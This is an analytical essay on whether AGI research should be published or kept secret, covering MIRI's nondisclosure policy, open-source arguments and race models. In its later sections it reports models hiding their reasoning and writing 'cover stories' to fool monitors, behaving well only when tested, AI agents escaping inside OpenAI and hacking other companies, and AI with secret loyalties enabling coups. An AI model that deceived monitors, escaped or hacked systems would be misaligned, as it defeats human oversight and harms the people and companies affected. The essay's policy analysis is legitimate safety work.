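In 2013 MIRI made technical research its main work, much of it mathematics discussed in workshops and public papers. According to the Open Philanthropy transcript, Muehlhauser told the critics at the October meeting that nobody else was going to make the technical progress. He also thought that technical research attracted cleverer people than strategy did and got more attention from academics. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI or about producing public goods. The answer matters for publication because MIRI would have to publish research meant as a public good, but could keep secret what it learned while building its own AI.

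Muehlhauser told Dai he hoped the technical work would also show which problems contained hidden dangers and should stay secret if possible. But people who look for hidden dangers in public may reveal the ones they find.

MIRI did check some results before releasing them. One was logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Salamon, by then a MIRI board member, recalled that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't dangerous, even though it involved no practical engineering. The group had done something similar with the earlier timeless decision theory. Nate Soares (2018) quotes her in *2018 Update* and adds that machine learning researchers don't use logical induction or MIRI's decision theories. That is some evidence against Dai's fear that the public mathematics would speed up AGI, but it isn't conclusive, because Soares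 himself thought it was very hard to know what ideas might follow from an insight five or ten years later.

### Nondisclosure by default

Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced a much stricter policy in his 2018 post. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Muehlhauser had talked about deciding each case, but the new policy kept results private by default. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) describes the policy as covering its research overall, so it applied beyond the new projects Soares was announcing.

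One of those projects shows why MIRI might have been nervous. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI was looking for a new foundation for this kind of optimization that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but easier to understand and to direct toward a chosen goal. If MIRI had succeeded, people with no interest in safety might have wanted to use the result too.

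Nate Soares used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't predict whether such work would be dangerous. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster, and publishing it would help nobody build a more powerful AI. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible. But they might turn out to be like probability theory, which can't sort photographs of cats on its own but was central to how people discovered machine learning.

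The second outcome mattered less to him if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, because MIRI's theories would have no time to inspire a new kind of capability research. In that case, the main benefit of the work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. The case for withholding the research therefore depended partly on AGI being a long way off, and people at MIRI disagreed about when it would arrive.

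Several of his reasons had little to do with information hazards. MIRI was in a hurry, and writing papers takes time. Its ideas were still half-confused, like the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory notes before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations, and he doubted that many people would benefit from reading them. He also thought that secrecy helped people think. Some researchers had been avoiding ideas because they hadn't had time to consider whether they might be dangerous. When MIRI held retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private, these researchers reported that they could think more freely.

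He added that many startup founders say working in secret helps them focus, and that early-stage science has often been done by people working alone or far from others. The reports from the retreats are more direct evidence, because they concern MIRI's own researchers. But the people who gave them knew what the retreats were for, and a retreat is pleasant in other ways. Still, the reports point to a problem with case-by-case decisions. If researchers must judge whether each thought is safe before sharing it even with a colleague, they will have fewer thoughts. The new policy let them talk first and consider publication later.

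### Whether outsiders can trust unpublished work

Some people had objected to MIRI's silence before it became policy. In 2013 Muehlhauser told Dai that Yudkowsky and his colleague Carl Shulman had known many strategic arguments for more than five years without writing them down. Dai found this crazy. The arguments couldn't help anyone outside MIRI, and he thought they were a poor guide even for MIRI because nobody else could check them. He also objected to telling newcomers they had to catch up on unpublished knowledge before they could contribute.

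Muehlhauser largely agreed, and said he had tried many ways of getting the two men to write faster. The writing was slow because there was a lot to write up, other projects seemed more valuable, and people didn't want to put their names to half-finished reasoning. None of these reasons concerns information hazards, so outsiders were wrong to attribute all of MIRI's silence in those years to caution.

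After 2018 MIRI deliberately kept most of its research private, and Nate Soares acknowledged that this would have drawbacks. MIRI would get less scientific feedback from outside, and would find it harder to recruit and assess new researchers. Donors would find it harder to tell whether its work was worth supporting. MIRI would also help other safety researchers less, though this didn't worry him much, since few of them seemed to be getting much from its papers. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. It could accept them now because money was less scarce and other groups were doing the outreach. So the change in policy doesn't necessarily mean that MIRI had discovered something frightening.

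At first, recruitment and funding held up surprisingly well. MIRI wrote in May 2019 that it would most likely reach six to eight hires by the end of that year. In 2020 it received more than $6 million, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Donors were evidently willing to pay for research they couldn't read, which shows that they trusted the people at MIRI but isn't evidence that the research was good.

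### "Largely failed"

In the same update, Soares wrote that the non-public MIRI project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was flawed.

Outsiders had to take his word for this as well. The admission makes MIRI more believable, since it could probably have hidden the failure for a while. But other researchers didn't learn from it which ideas to avoid, and someone else may since have spent years on the same ones.

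Soares was judging the research, not the policy of secrecy. In 2018 he had expected the policy to make research significantly faster overall, and in 2020 slow progress was part of the reason he lost hope. That looks bad for the policy, though the research might have been even slower without it. Publishing might have helped outside critics notice sooner if the theory was flawed, but it would have made little difference if the subject was too hard.

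Keeping the failed project secret may not have prevented much harm, because an approach that doesn't work is of limited use to a careless builder. But MIRI couldn't have known in 2018 that the project would fail. There may also have been something in it worth hiding, since some of the staff still hoped to rescue it in 2020 and Soares still had some hope for the theory.

MIRI wrote in 2020 that most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default and that its public work was not representative of the whole. That year's public work included new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when none of one's hypotheses is exactly true.

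In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee gave a personal view that the Agent Foundations research, a mathematical programme MIRI had pursued largely in public, was a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee considered the big research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing. This contrast is suggestive, but it can't show that openness made the difference, because the projects were also about different things. Public research has a better chance of becoming foundational in any case, because people can use only the ideas they hear about.

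Yudkowsky remained cautious about sharing ideas that might lead to AGI. In a long published conversation with him, fellow AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the possibility of another surprising revolution in AI. Yudkowsky said that anyone who sincerely believed they knew what kind of revolution might lead to AGI should tell very few, carefully selected people. He also wouldn't give a precise probability that some unexpected development would save humanity. He said it was less than 10%, but suspected he wouldn't publish a precise figure if he had one.

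### MIRI goes public

In 2023 MIRI changed direction again. It had concluded that safety research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it had found the public more receptive to its warnings than expected. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* puts policy and communications ahead of research and describes candid communication as a good default.

By December 2025, MIRI had one team for communications and another for governance, and their work that year included a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI (2025) mentions a small amount of in-house technical research on AI safety, but doesn't say whether that research is still secret by default. Even if the secrecy policy is still in force, it matters much less than it did in 2018 because so little of MIRI's work is now technical.

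MIRI now talks openly about how powerful AI has become. Its 2026 updates include a memo about an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in geometry, and the launch of AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. Bostrom pointed out that warnings like these can be attention hazards. But AI companies were already advertising what their models could do, so MIRI was unlikely to give careless builders new ideas by repeating it.

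Its leaders also complain when companies keep quiet about accidents. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recounted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI in May and begun hacking other companies in July. They criticized OpenAI for not admitting this until the end of July, and then only partly. Wanting quick disclosure of such incidents is consistent with wanting AGI designs kept secret, because a company can disclose that an AI escaped without explaining how to build one.

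## The reply that secrecy concentrates risk

Outsiders had to take MIRI's word about research they couldn't see. They lost little because the main project largely failed, but they would have far more to lose from a secret project that succeeded. Hibbard argued in 2008 that people who build an AGI are making decisions for all of humanity, so humanity should be able to see what they are doing. He and other open-source builders also thought that closed groups overlook their own mistakes and can't keep secrets for long, and that careful builders could win an open contest.

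### Power over everyone else

Hibbard's argument about power begins with agents, people who act for others, as officials do for voters and company managers do for shareholders. An agent may serve his own interests instead, and secrecy makes this easier to get away with. The designers of an AGI, and the people who control its funding, act for everyone "whether they like it or not", because everyone will have to live with the result. But nobody elects them, and the law doesn't treat them as humanity's agents. Hibbard expected them to be intensely tempted to put their own interests first. He wanted the law to recognize their role and to require transparency, including an open-source design.

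The owners of an AGI could do a lot of harm without meaning to. Hibbard predicted that under existing economic rules, machines able to do every job would make their owners rich and leave everyone else with no way to earn a living. He also expected that people would buy artificial extensions to their brains, and that those who could afford only poor ones would be unable to follow political debates among the most intelligent humans and machines.

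Four years later he argued about this with Muehlhauser in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). Hibbard said he was less worried about an AI that kills everyone because it can't learn human values than about one that knows exactly what its "wealthy and powerful human masters" want and dominates everyone else for them. Muehlhauser was just as worried about altruistic builders who don't take unintended consequences seriously. He agreed that an AI clever enough to destroy humanity could learn what people value, but thought it might not care. Hibbard attributed the disagreement to intuition and said he had no proof that the technical problem could be solved.

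Whether publishing is wise depends partly on who is right. If the main danger is a few people controlling a working AGI, it helps to have more groups able to build one. If the main danger is that builders lose control, more groups mean more chances of disaster. One reader of the dialogue argued that domination by a few people would be much less bad than loss of control. Even if an AGI built for an exclusive club spent only 0.001% of its resources on things the rest of humanity cares about, he thought, that would still be vastly better than an AGI that cared about no one. This assumes that the club wishes other people at least a little good, which we can't be sure of from history. He also thought that a project serving a club would struggle to find money and support. Another reader suggested that he reconsider the argument with "AI project" replaced by "company".

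A more practical objection is that an open design does little to restrain whoever owns the computers. A company could publish all its code and still be the only one able to afford to run it, and the code wouldn't show what the company had asked its AGI to do. A company could also keep its code secret but let inspectors watch how it uses the system. Hibbard could answer that people need to see the design to know whether it favors its owners. That is a good reason to publish an AGI's goals, but a weaker one to publish how to build it.

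Muehlhauser also doubted that the public would use the information wisely, though he thought experts might do no better. Hibbard found this frustrating too, but pointed out that the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements had all had some success. He hoped for a similar movement to make AI benefit everyone. Goertzel and Pitt were more suspicious of experts than of the public. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints".

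### More people looking for mistakes

Hibbard's second reason for openness was that a design should have as many intelligent critics as possible. Goertzel and Pitt relied on Linus's law for the same point, and added that outside theorists can find flaws in a public design at the conceptual stage. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of noticing a flaw, ten reviewers have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 300 have about a 95% chance. In practice the chances aren't independent, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. An open project can reduce this overlap by attracting reviewers from other fields, as long as they read the code.

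Hibbard thought outside criticism would be needed even if someone claimed to have proved an AI safe. People had already disagreed about whether such a proof was possible. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, produced a proof in 2006 that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it evolved. Hibbard didn't accept the distinction, because an AI's intentions exist in a physical machine. Proving that they will never change would require proving that the AI can protect the part of the machine that holds them.

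This may be asking too much. Engineers find it useful to prove that a program does what it should as long as the computer works, and a similar proof about an AGI would be worth having. But Hibbard's case for openness doesn't depend on who won that argument. If no proof is possible, inspection by many people is the best alternative. If someone writes a proof, outsiders can check it for errors and confirm that the real design meets its conditions.

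A closed group can now get some of this checking done without outsiders. In the 2026 podcast interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel told Shapira that language models are already good at working with proof-checking software such as Lean. He said the harder problem is that nobody has a workable formal description of the human world. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions are true, and outsiders may notice a false one that the authors take for granted.

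Reviewers can also help the wrong people. In a discussion of *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter noted that the FBI may be much better than terrorists at finding weaknesses that terrorists could exploit, so it would be unwise for the FBI to blog about them. The same goes for public reviews of an AGI design if the reviewers are cleverer than the hostile builders who read them. A private report to the developers would avoid this problem, but the public would have to trust the developers to act on it.

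### Danger that doesn't show in the code

Linus's law is about programs that people can read. The behavior of a modern AI system comes mostly from its trained weights, which nobody wrote by hand. Suppose a system is helpful in ordinary use but starts sabotaging its owner's work once it controls a certain kind of computer network. A reviewer could read all the code that trains and runs it and find nothing wrong.

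More testers can help with some dangers of this kind. Suppose the system goes wrong at random in one task out of a million. A company that runs 100,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. If a thousand outside groups run 10,000 tests each, at least one of them will almost certainly see it. But these groups need a working system to test, and the source code alone won't give them one unless they can afford to train it. The company could let them use its own copy without publishing anything.

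Even ten million tests show little about a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Until recently, researchers could catch some bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy their monitors. The article draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. If they are right, a model's written reasoning can mislead many reviewers as easily as one.

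Publishing the weights would let outsiders study them directly and design tests the developer hadn't thought of. It would also give the system to anyone who wants to misuse it. Supervised access is a compromise, but the developer then chooses what testers see and may not offer them its strongest models.

Goertzel and Pitt noted in 2012 that inspection depends on how a system stores its knowledge. They wanted a community of AGIs that would examine each other's minds and correct any member that went wrong. This would be easiest for systems like Cyc, which stores its knowledge as explicit statements in logic. The builders' case for many reviewers was therefore strongest for this kind of system, but most AGI researchers doubted that it could ever reach advanced AGI with a feasible amount of computing power. OpenCog combined readable logic with a part that works more like a neural network. Its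 design included a way for one copy to translate its thoughts for another, but nobody had built that feature yet.

### What secrecy does for insiders

A closed group may also refuse to correct known mistakes. In *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay about military technology, Kantrowitz (1989) distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from cherished errors, which protect somebody's prestige, political position or funding. Correcting a cherished error therefore means a fight. The two sides argue in journals and at meetings if the science is open, but in a secret project the side with more political strength tends to win, even though both still use scientific jargon.

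Kantrowitz thought that secrecy benefits insiders. Access to deeper secrets gives them status and is the main source of power for many of them, so it isn't surprising that they consider publication dangerous. An official can also tell critics that they would agree with him if they knew what he knows. *Security Classification of Information* describes this argument and warns that using secrecy to limit debate can damage a government's credibility. One example it gives is the unnecessary secrecy about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s.

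Kantrowitz's evidence that people abuse secrecy includes President Reagan's 1982 executive order, which forbids officials to classify information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment. Kantrowitz takes the list as a short guide to how people use secrecy. He admits that researchers like himself start with a strong bias toward openness, because publishing advances their careers.

Kantrowitz explained the success of secret projects in the Second World War by arguing that corruption takes time to spread. A group that forms in an emergency brings good habits from open science, and for a while its members won't tolerate people who use secrecy to get promoted. This would explain a success like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It would also mean that a closed AGI project could work well for a few years and then slowly get worse, while its supporters could still cite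 its early success as a reason to keep it closed.

*Thoughts on the weapon of openness* calls this plausible but notes that Kantrowitz gives few examples and fewer sources. Private companies, for instance, routinely develop good products in secret. A commenter added that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, had worked in secret for decades without obvious decay. It had probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, years before anyone published it. If the drawbacks of secrecy stay roughly constant, an organization may reasonably decide to keep accepting them. Kantrowitz's argument depends on their growing over time, and nobody in the discussion had good evidence that they do.

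He has a partial answer about companies, since he worried mainly about work that faces neither public scrutiny nor a free market. A company that sells a bad product loses customers, even if it hides how it makes the product. But this check doesn't work on an AGI that a company keeps for itself. Such a company's most cherished error might be the belief that its AGI is safe, and no customers could find out that it isn't.

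Kantrowitz proposed that people with no access to the secrets run small open research programs alongside the secret ones. His model was cryptography, where a handful of academic mathematicians had begun publishing work on codes. The NSA objected that this work might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz took this as an admission that a small open program could find things that large secret ones had missed. The same arrangement might suit AGI safety. Without seeing any company's design, outside researchers could look for general ways that a type of system fails. They would give the public some independent knowledge, but they couldn't find a fault specific to one secret model.

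### Whether closed groups can keep their secrets

A closed project protects the world from careless and hostile builders only while it keeps them out. Goertzel and Pitt listed several ways it could fail. Somebody might corrupt its leaders, outsiders might take the AGI by force, or a member might defect for money or power, or because of a quarrel. They didn't think any group could be confident it was immune. They also wrote that balancing these dangers rigorously was impossible, and that neither openness nor secrecy "qualifies as a panacea".

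Goertzel later made the argument depend on what kind of system an AGI turns out to be. In *Transparent AGI*, he conceded that if AGI depends on one fairly simple trick, there is a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, assuming one trusts the people who know it. He expected a messier system that would combine many components and take years to build. Big companies have constant staff turnover, so he thought such a system was bound to leak while it was still being built. He doubted that a government laboratory would do any better, given how many spies there are.

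But a thief who gets one component of a messy system still has to find or build the others, so the complexity that makes leaks more likely also makes each leak less useful. By contrast, a single employee can memorize a simple trick and leave with all of it.

A case at OpenAI in October 2026 illustrates the danger from insiders. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device, which officials said was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the company found the device around 30 September in one of its San Francisco offices. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, and the engineer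 pleaded not guilty.

If the charge is true, somebody OpenAI trusted was able to bug one of its meeting rooms. That doesn't show that OpenAI fails to protect what matters most for building or running a model. But the case became public because somebody noticed the device, and a competent thief would try to avoid detection.

Even poor secrecy can delay the spread of a design. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a closed project has a 20% chance each year of losing its design to a thief. It would then have about a 51% chance of keeping the design secret for three years, whereas a project that publishes gives its design away on the first day. A theft also usually gives the design to only one group, while publication lets anyone with the skill and money use it.

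Open-source builders can reply that a group that steals a secret design is, more or less by definition, a bad one. When a design is public, careful people get it too, and everyone knows to prepare for its misuse, whereas a successful thief gives no such warning. This is a good point if defenders can use the warning. But if the design lets whoever gets it build an AGI that nobody can stop, defenders would probably prefer that fewer people had it.

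### Whether careful builders would win

Hibbard's answer to malicious and incompetent builders was for "benign and competent people" to build AI first. Their AIs would then stop the bad ones. He thought the good side had an advantage because AI would probably appear first in a liberal democracy, whose government could draw on more technology than any other institution. He added that this government would need an informed public to keep its intentions good.

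He relied on winning the race because he thought nobody could slow it. Companies wanted to cut costs, he argued, investors and armies wanted an edge over their rivals, and doctors wanted cures. Muehlhauser replied that the most promising AGI work came from a few people who might change their minds. He said that if Einstein hadn't thought of general relativity, somebody else would have, but perhaps decades later. He thought persuading a few key scientists could delay important insights into AGI by years or decades. If he was right that so much depends on a few insights, publishing one of them would give it to others long before they would have found it themselves.

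An open project also has to compete with richer companies that can read its work and hire its staff. Goertzel argued in *Transparent AGI* that money wouldn't lure everyone away, because OpenAI's founders were already rich and he and his colleagues at OpenCog were "crazy / idealistic". He also noted that Linux was doing better than the big companies' operating systems in some important ways. But he warned on his own website that OpenAI, though it was starting with open-source development, hadn't committed to openness in the long term. By 2024 the company was withholding the weights and training recipe of its o1 model.

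Goertzel had another argument, which doesn't depend on who is richer. He expected an open project to produce a better AGI than a closed one, because a more diverse group would work on it and commercial goals wouldn't blind them to certain risks. People usually ask whether it would be safer to publish a particular AGI or lock it up, which assumes the AGI would be the same either way. A small, skilled and altruistic team could also take the public code and perfect its own version. So he wanted to compare the total danger from nasty groups, well-meaning groups, and groups with narrow commercial or military aims.

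For example, suppose openness raises the chance that nasty groups cause a disaster from 2% to 6%, but lowers the chance that groups with narrow aims cause one from 10% to 5%. If nothing else changes and we add the chances, openness reduces the total from 12% to 11%. If the risk from nasty groups rises to 8% instead, the total goes up to 13% and openness is worse. Goertzel gave no figures, and he said he had no "knockout argument" for openness, but he argued that the other side didn't have one either.

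The hope that good AIs will restrain bad ones depends heavily on having enough time. Hibbard forecast gradual progress, which would leave plenty. He expected people to get used to talking computers and household robots and start a serious political debate. Democratic governments would then respond during the years or decades that a human-level AI would need to learn from the world before any explosive increase in intelligence.

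The record supports the first part of this better than the second. People have had years to get to know less-than-human AI, and politicians argue about it. But Mills reports that recent breakthroughs inside OpenAI and Anthropic have shocked their own researchers, and the public can't get used to models it hasn't seen. Modern systems also learn a great deal from text and from trial and error on computers, so their learning doesn't have to take as long as a human childhood.

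Goertzel expects a much shorter interval than Hibbard did. He told Shapira that a human-level AGI would probably become significantly superhuman within six months to a year, and "way superhuman" in another year or two. He thinks it could become ten to a hundred times more efficient on the same hardware by rewriting its own software, and that better chips could then bring a similar improvement. On that timeline, a government that needed two years to agree on a response would be too late.

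In their paper, Goertzel and Pitt argue that a community of roughly equal AGIs can correct a member that goes wrong. But they concede that the community offers no protection against a single member that goes through a hard takeoff while its ethics change, because the others become powerless. Their best hope is that the others would react before the rogue took over the resources the others still control. Networks such as the file-sharing system BitTorrent stay healthy in a similar way, as long as most of their members follow the rules.

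Closed development is still unsafe in a fast takeoff, because the outcome depends on whoever builds AGI first and a closed group would have to win that race. Hibbard found the Singularity Institute's plan puzzling for this reason. He asked whether the institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react and before any of the institute's much richer competitors could build one.

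### Why Hibbard rejected the comparison with weapons

Critics of openness can point out that nobody wants to publish plans for a nuclear bomb. Hibbard accepted that humanity has arguably gained from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret, but he thought AI differed from these weapons in two ways.

People who keep AI secret have more to gain from using it than people who keep nuclear or biological weapons secret. Hibbard wrote that these weapons are only useful for hurting people. An elite that used them would destroy the economy it lives on and lose its legitimacy, so it has a reason to hold back. But an elite that used AI selfishly would keep the economy running and become more powerful. AI can also help its owners stop anyone else from building it, which is much less true of nuclear and biological weapons, so an AI monopoly might last.

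Both differences give people outside the elite good reason to worry. The first is a little overstated, since a government can gain a lot by threatening to use nuclear weapons. But threats work only on people who fear destruction, while an AI could make its owners richer and better informed every day without any threats.

This reply doesn't refute the usual reason for keeping weapon designs secret, which is to keep them from people who would misuse them. If selfish use of AI is tempting for an elite, it is also tempting for anyone who downloads the design. A careless builder might also lose control of an AGI he meant to use well. And if the first owner can stop everyone else, it is especially important that he not be careless or hostile. So the comparison with weapons is still a reason not to give the design to everyone, even though it doesn't justify trusting the insiders.

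Goertzel and Pitt add that AI is harder to control than nuclear technology. Nuclear programs tend to have large physical effects that foreign countries can detect from a distance, while a country that broke a ban on AGI would be much harder to catch. This casts doubt on Hibbard's later hope that governments would find and stop secret projects, though they might still notice an unusually large computing center.

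Kantrowitz cited nuclear weapons in his argument for openness. He thought people had managed to live with them because satellites and arms control treaties provided some openness, and that later technologies, including AI, would require much more of it. But satellites and treaties reveal what weapons a country has without revealing how to make a warhead. Under an equivalent for AI, the public would know which systems exist and what their owners do with them, while the designs would stay unpublished.

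### AI that only its makers can use

Hibbard worried in general terms about a small group with an AGI. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published in 2025 by the research group Forethought, describes in detail how such a group might take over a country. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people and remove that check.

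They describe three dangers. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that person. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems might pass the loyalties on to the AI they help build. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

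Openness helps with some of this. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share information about what their models can do and how they use them, and to give several independent groups access to powerful capabilities. But they also want strong security, partly because an intruder could tamper with a model or steal a copy that lacks safeguards. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty may not find it in readable code, which is a problem for any reviewer of a trained system.

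Their third danger looks less remote since Mills's report. Her sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. One proposal would keep the best AI inside the companies and share its benefits with the world through products in fields like science and mathematics.

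The two companies are withholding models because the models seem dangerous, and nobody in the article accuses either of planning to seize power. But withholding them still leaves a few people with sole access to the most capable AI. As models get stronger, the reason to withhold them gets better and the people who keep them gain more power. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Outsiders have little chance of judging whether these employees are right.

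Keeping models internal hasn't protected outsiders from them either. Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Those are sensible policies, but the public needs some way to check that the companies follow them. Requiring companies to report incidents and let outside inspectors see their tests, for example, could make this possible without the models being published.

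### Goertzel's current view

Goertzel still wants AGI to be open. He told Shapira in 2026 that he was "more d/acc than e/acc", meaning that he favors speeding up decentralized AI rather than AI in general. He expects human-level AGI around 2029 and thinks the most dangerous period will be between then and superintelligence, when people will try to use AGIs for their own ends. He asks whether we should be more afraid of many groups around the world having an AGI or of "Trump, Xi Jinping, and Putin each controlling" one. He fears an arms race in which each leader's AGI has to improve itself faster than the others. He would like a benevolent, democratic world government to set the pace but doesn't expect one in the next few years.

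Those aren't the only two possibilities, since companies could control the first AGIs, or governments could agree on limits. Many groups could also have an arms race, and under the many-builders model, each one would add another chance of disaster.

Goertzel plans to run open-source AGI on a worldwide network of computers with no central owner. He doesn't expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic, and he thinks a large community of volunteer developers, like the one behind Linux, is his only way to beat them. When Shapira asked whether he would speed up or slow down everyone's AI research equally if he could, he chose to speed it up, saying he would probably reach AGI first anyway. That is a lot to assume when those companies have so much more computing power. He also has a financial interest in the plan, because his organization SingularityNET belongs to an alliance that pays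 developers in its own cryptocurrency, whose market value Shapira put at $541 million.

Goertzel expects a network of AIs to cooperate after superintelligence arrives, because they could share thoughts directly and would solve more problems together than by fighting. He believes he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself. He hasn't been able to prove the same for an AGI barely at human level, the stage he considers most dangerous. He also hasn't convinced himself that an AGI with nasty values would become kind as it got smarter. This leaves a serious gap in his case for open code, because a hostile builder could use the code to create an AGI with nasty values, and a careless one might do so by accident.

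## What each kind of openness does to a race

Publishing a design could make AGI more dangerous even if nobody who reads it means any harm. Suppose the leading group is a year ahead and needs six months to test its system before switching it on. It can run the tests and still finish first. If it publishes its methods and its nearest rival closes the gap to two months, the leading group can no longer do both. It may skip the tests because it wants to win, or because it thinks the rival would be even less careful.

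This is the main argument against openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, where Bostrom separately judges each kind of openness he lists. It applies mostly to promptly releasing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

### The short run and the long run

Bostrom favored nearly every kind of openness for the near future. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a company that releases its code lets more people use techniques that already exist. Over a longer period the effect is less clear. A company that can't keep its ideas to itself earns less from them, so forcing every company to publish might reduce spending on research and slow AI down. A lab that publishes by choice probably speeds AI up, especially if it publishes theory. Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm at that stage, partly because self-driving vehicles might save many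 of the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year.

In his view, the value of getting superintelligence early depends on whose lives count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mostly about people alive today has a strong reason to want superintelligence early if it would prevent most of those deaths. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care much more about avoiding extinction, because a delay of a few years matters little compared with losing the whole future. Earlier superintelligence might also prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered plague, but would leave less time to prepare for the AI itself.

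### How a leader can use its lead

A leader with time to spare can stop making its system smarter while it finishes a safety mechanism that nobody could build until the rest of the system existed. It can also run a safe version that performs worse. If the safe version is a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a leader with rivals close behind would lose its lead by using it, but a leader far ahead could use it while looking for a faster safe version or while governments agreed to ban the unsafe kind. Publishing code and science lets rivals catch up, so the leader loses both options.

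A closer race also makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom counts this in favor of openness, but he isn't sure who would gain. If everybody has the algorithms, the developers with the most computing power do best, and they are mostly governments and companies that are already powerful. If computers are already fast enough and only one last idea is missing, publication helps small groups, because any of them might have the idea. Openness could then give a small group control of the future, which supporters of openness want to prevent.

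He also fears that many developers will have advanced AI and nobody will be able to make them cooperate. If designing a devastating microbe is cheap and defending against it is ruinously expensive, a single developer could cause a catastrophe. A few leading developers might find it easier to agree on rules. He therefore tentatively concludes that the political effects of a closer race increase existential risk on balance, even though they make monopoly less likely.

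### Safety methods, goals and capabilities

Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Builders can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they see every day whether a system can do its job. Outside critics should therefore add more to safety work than to capability work. Outsiders may also be more motivated to work on safety, since everyone shares the benefits. An unusually altruistic group might lose by letting outsiders in, because they may care less about safety than its own members do.

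Bostrom also favors openness about a project's goals and about who governs it. The public can then support projects whose goals many people share, and a rival that expects to benefit from the leader's success has less reason to rush. But anybody can announce noble goals, so he suggests some commitments that are harder to fake, such as joint research ventures and companies owning shares in one another.

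Openness about capabilities, meaning what a system can do and how fast its makers expect it to improve, has mixed effects. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, and a clear warning could bring money to safety research when it is most needed. A government would also know exactly when to take over a leading project. But rivals also learn how close the race is, and they may respond by taking more risks.

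The harm from publishing code also depends on how far off dangerous AI is. If it is far off, other people will know today's results by the time it arrives anyway, so a project could publish now and close later, as Sutskever planned for OpenAI. But Bostrom noted that a project that can close whenever it likes hasn't really promised to share AI, so its openness does little to reassure its rivals.

### A model of the race

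*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument about racing as a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

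A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. No team wants a disaster, so none is a hostile builder. *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When *µ* is small, a weak team can easily win by cutting its precautions.

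The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no team would do better by changing only its own safety level. With two teams, the calculation depends on what they know:

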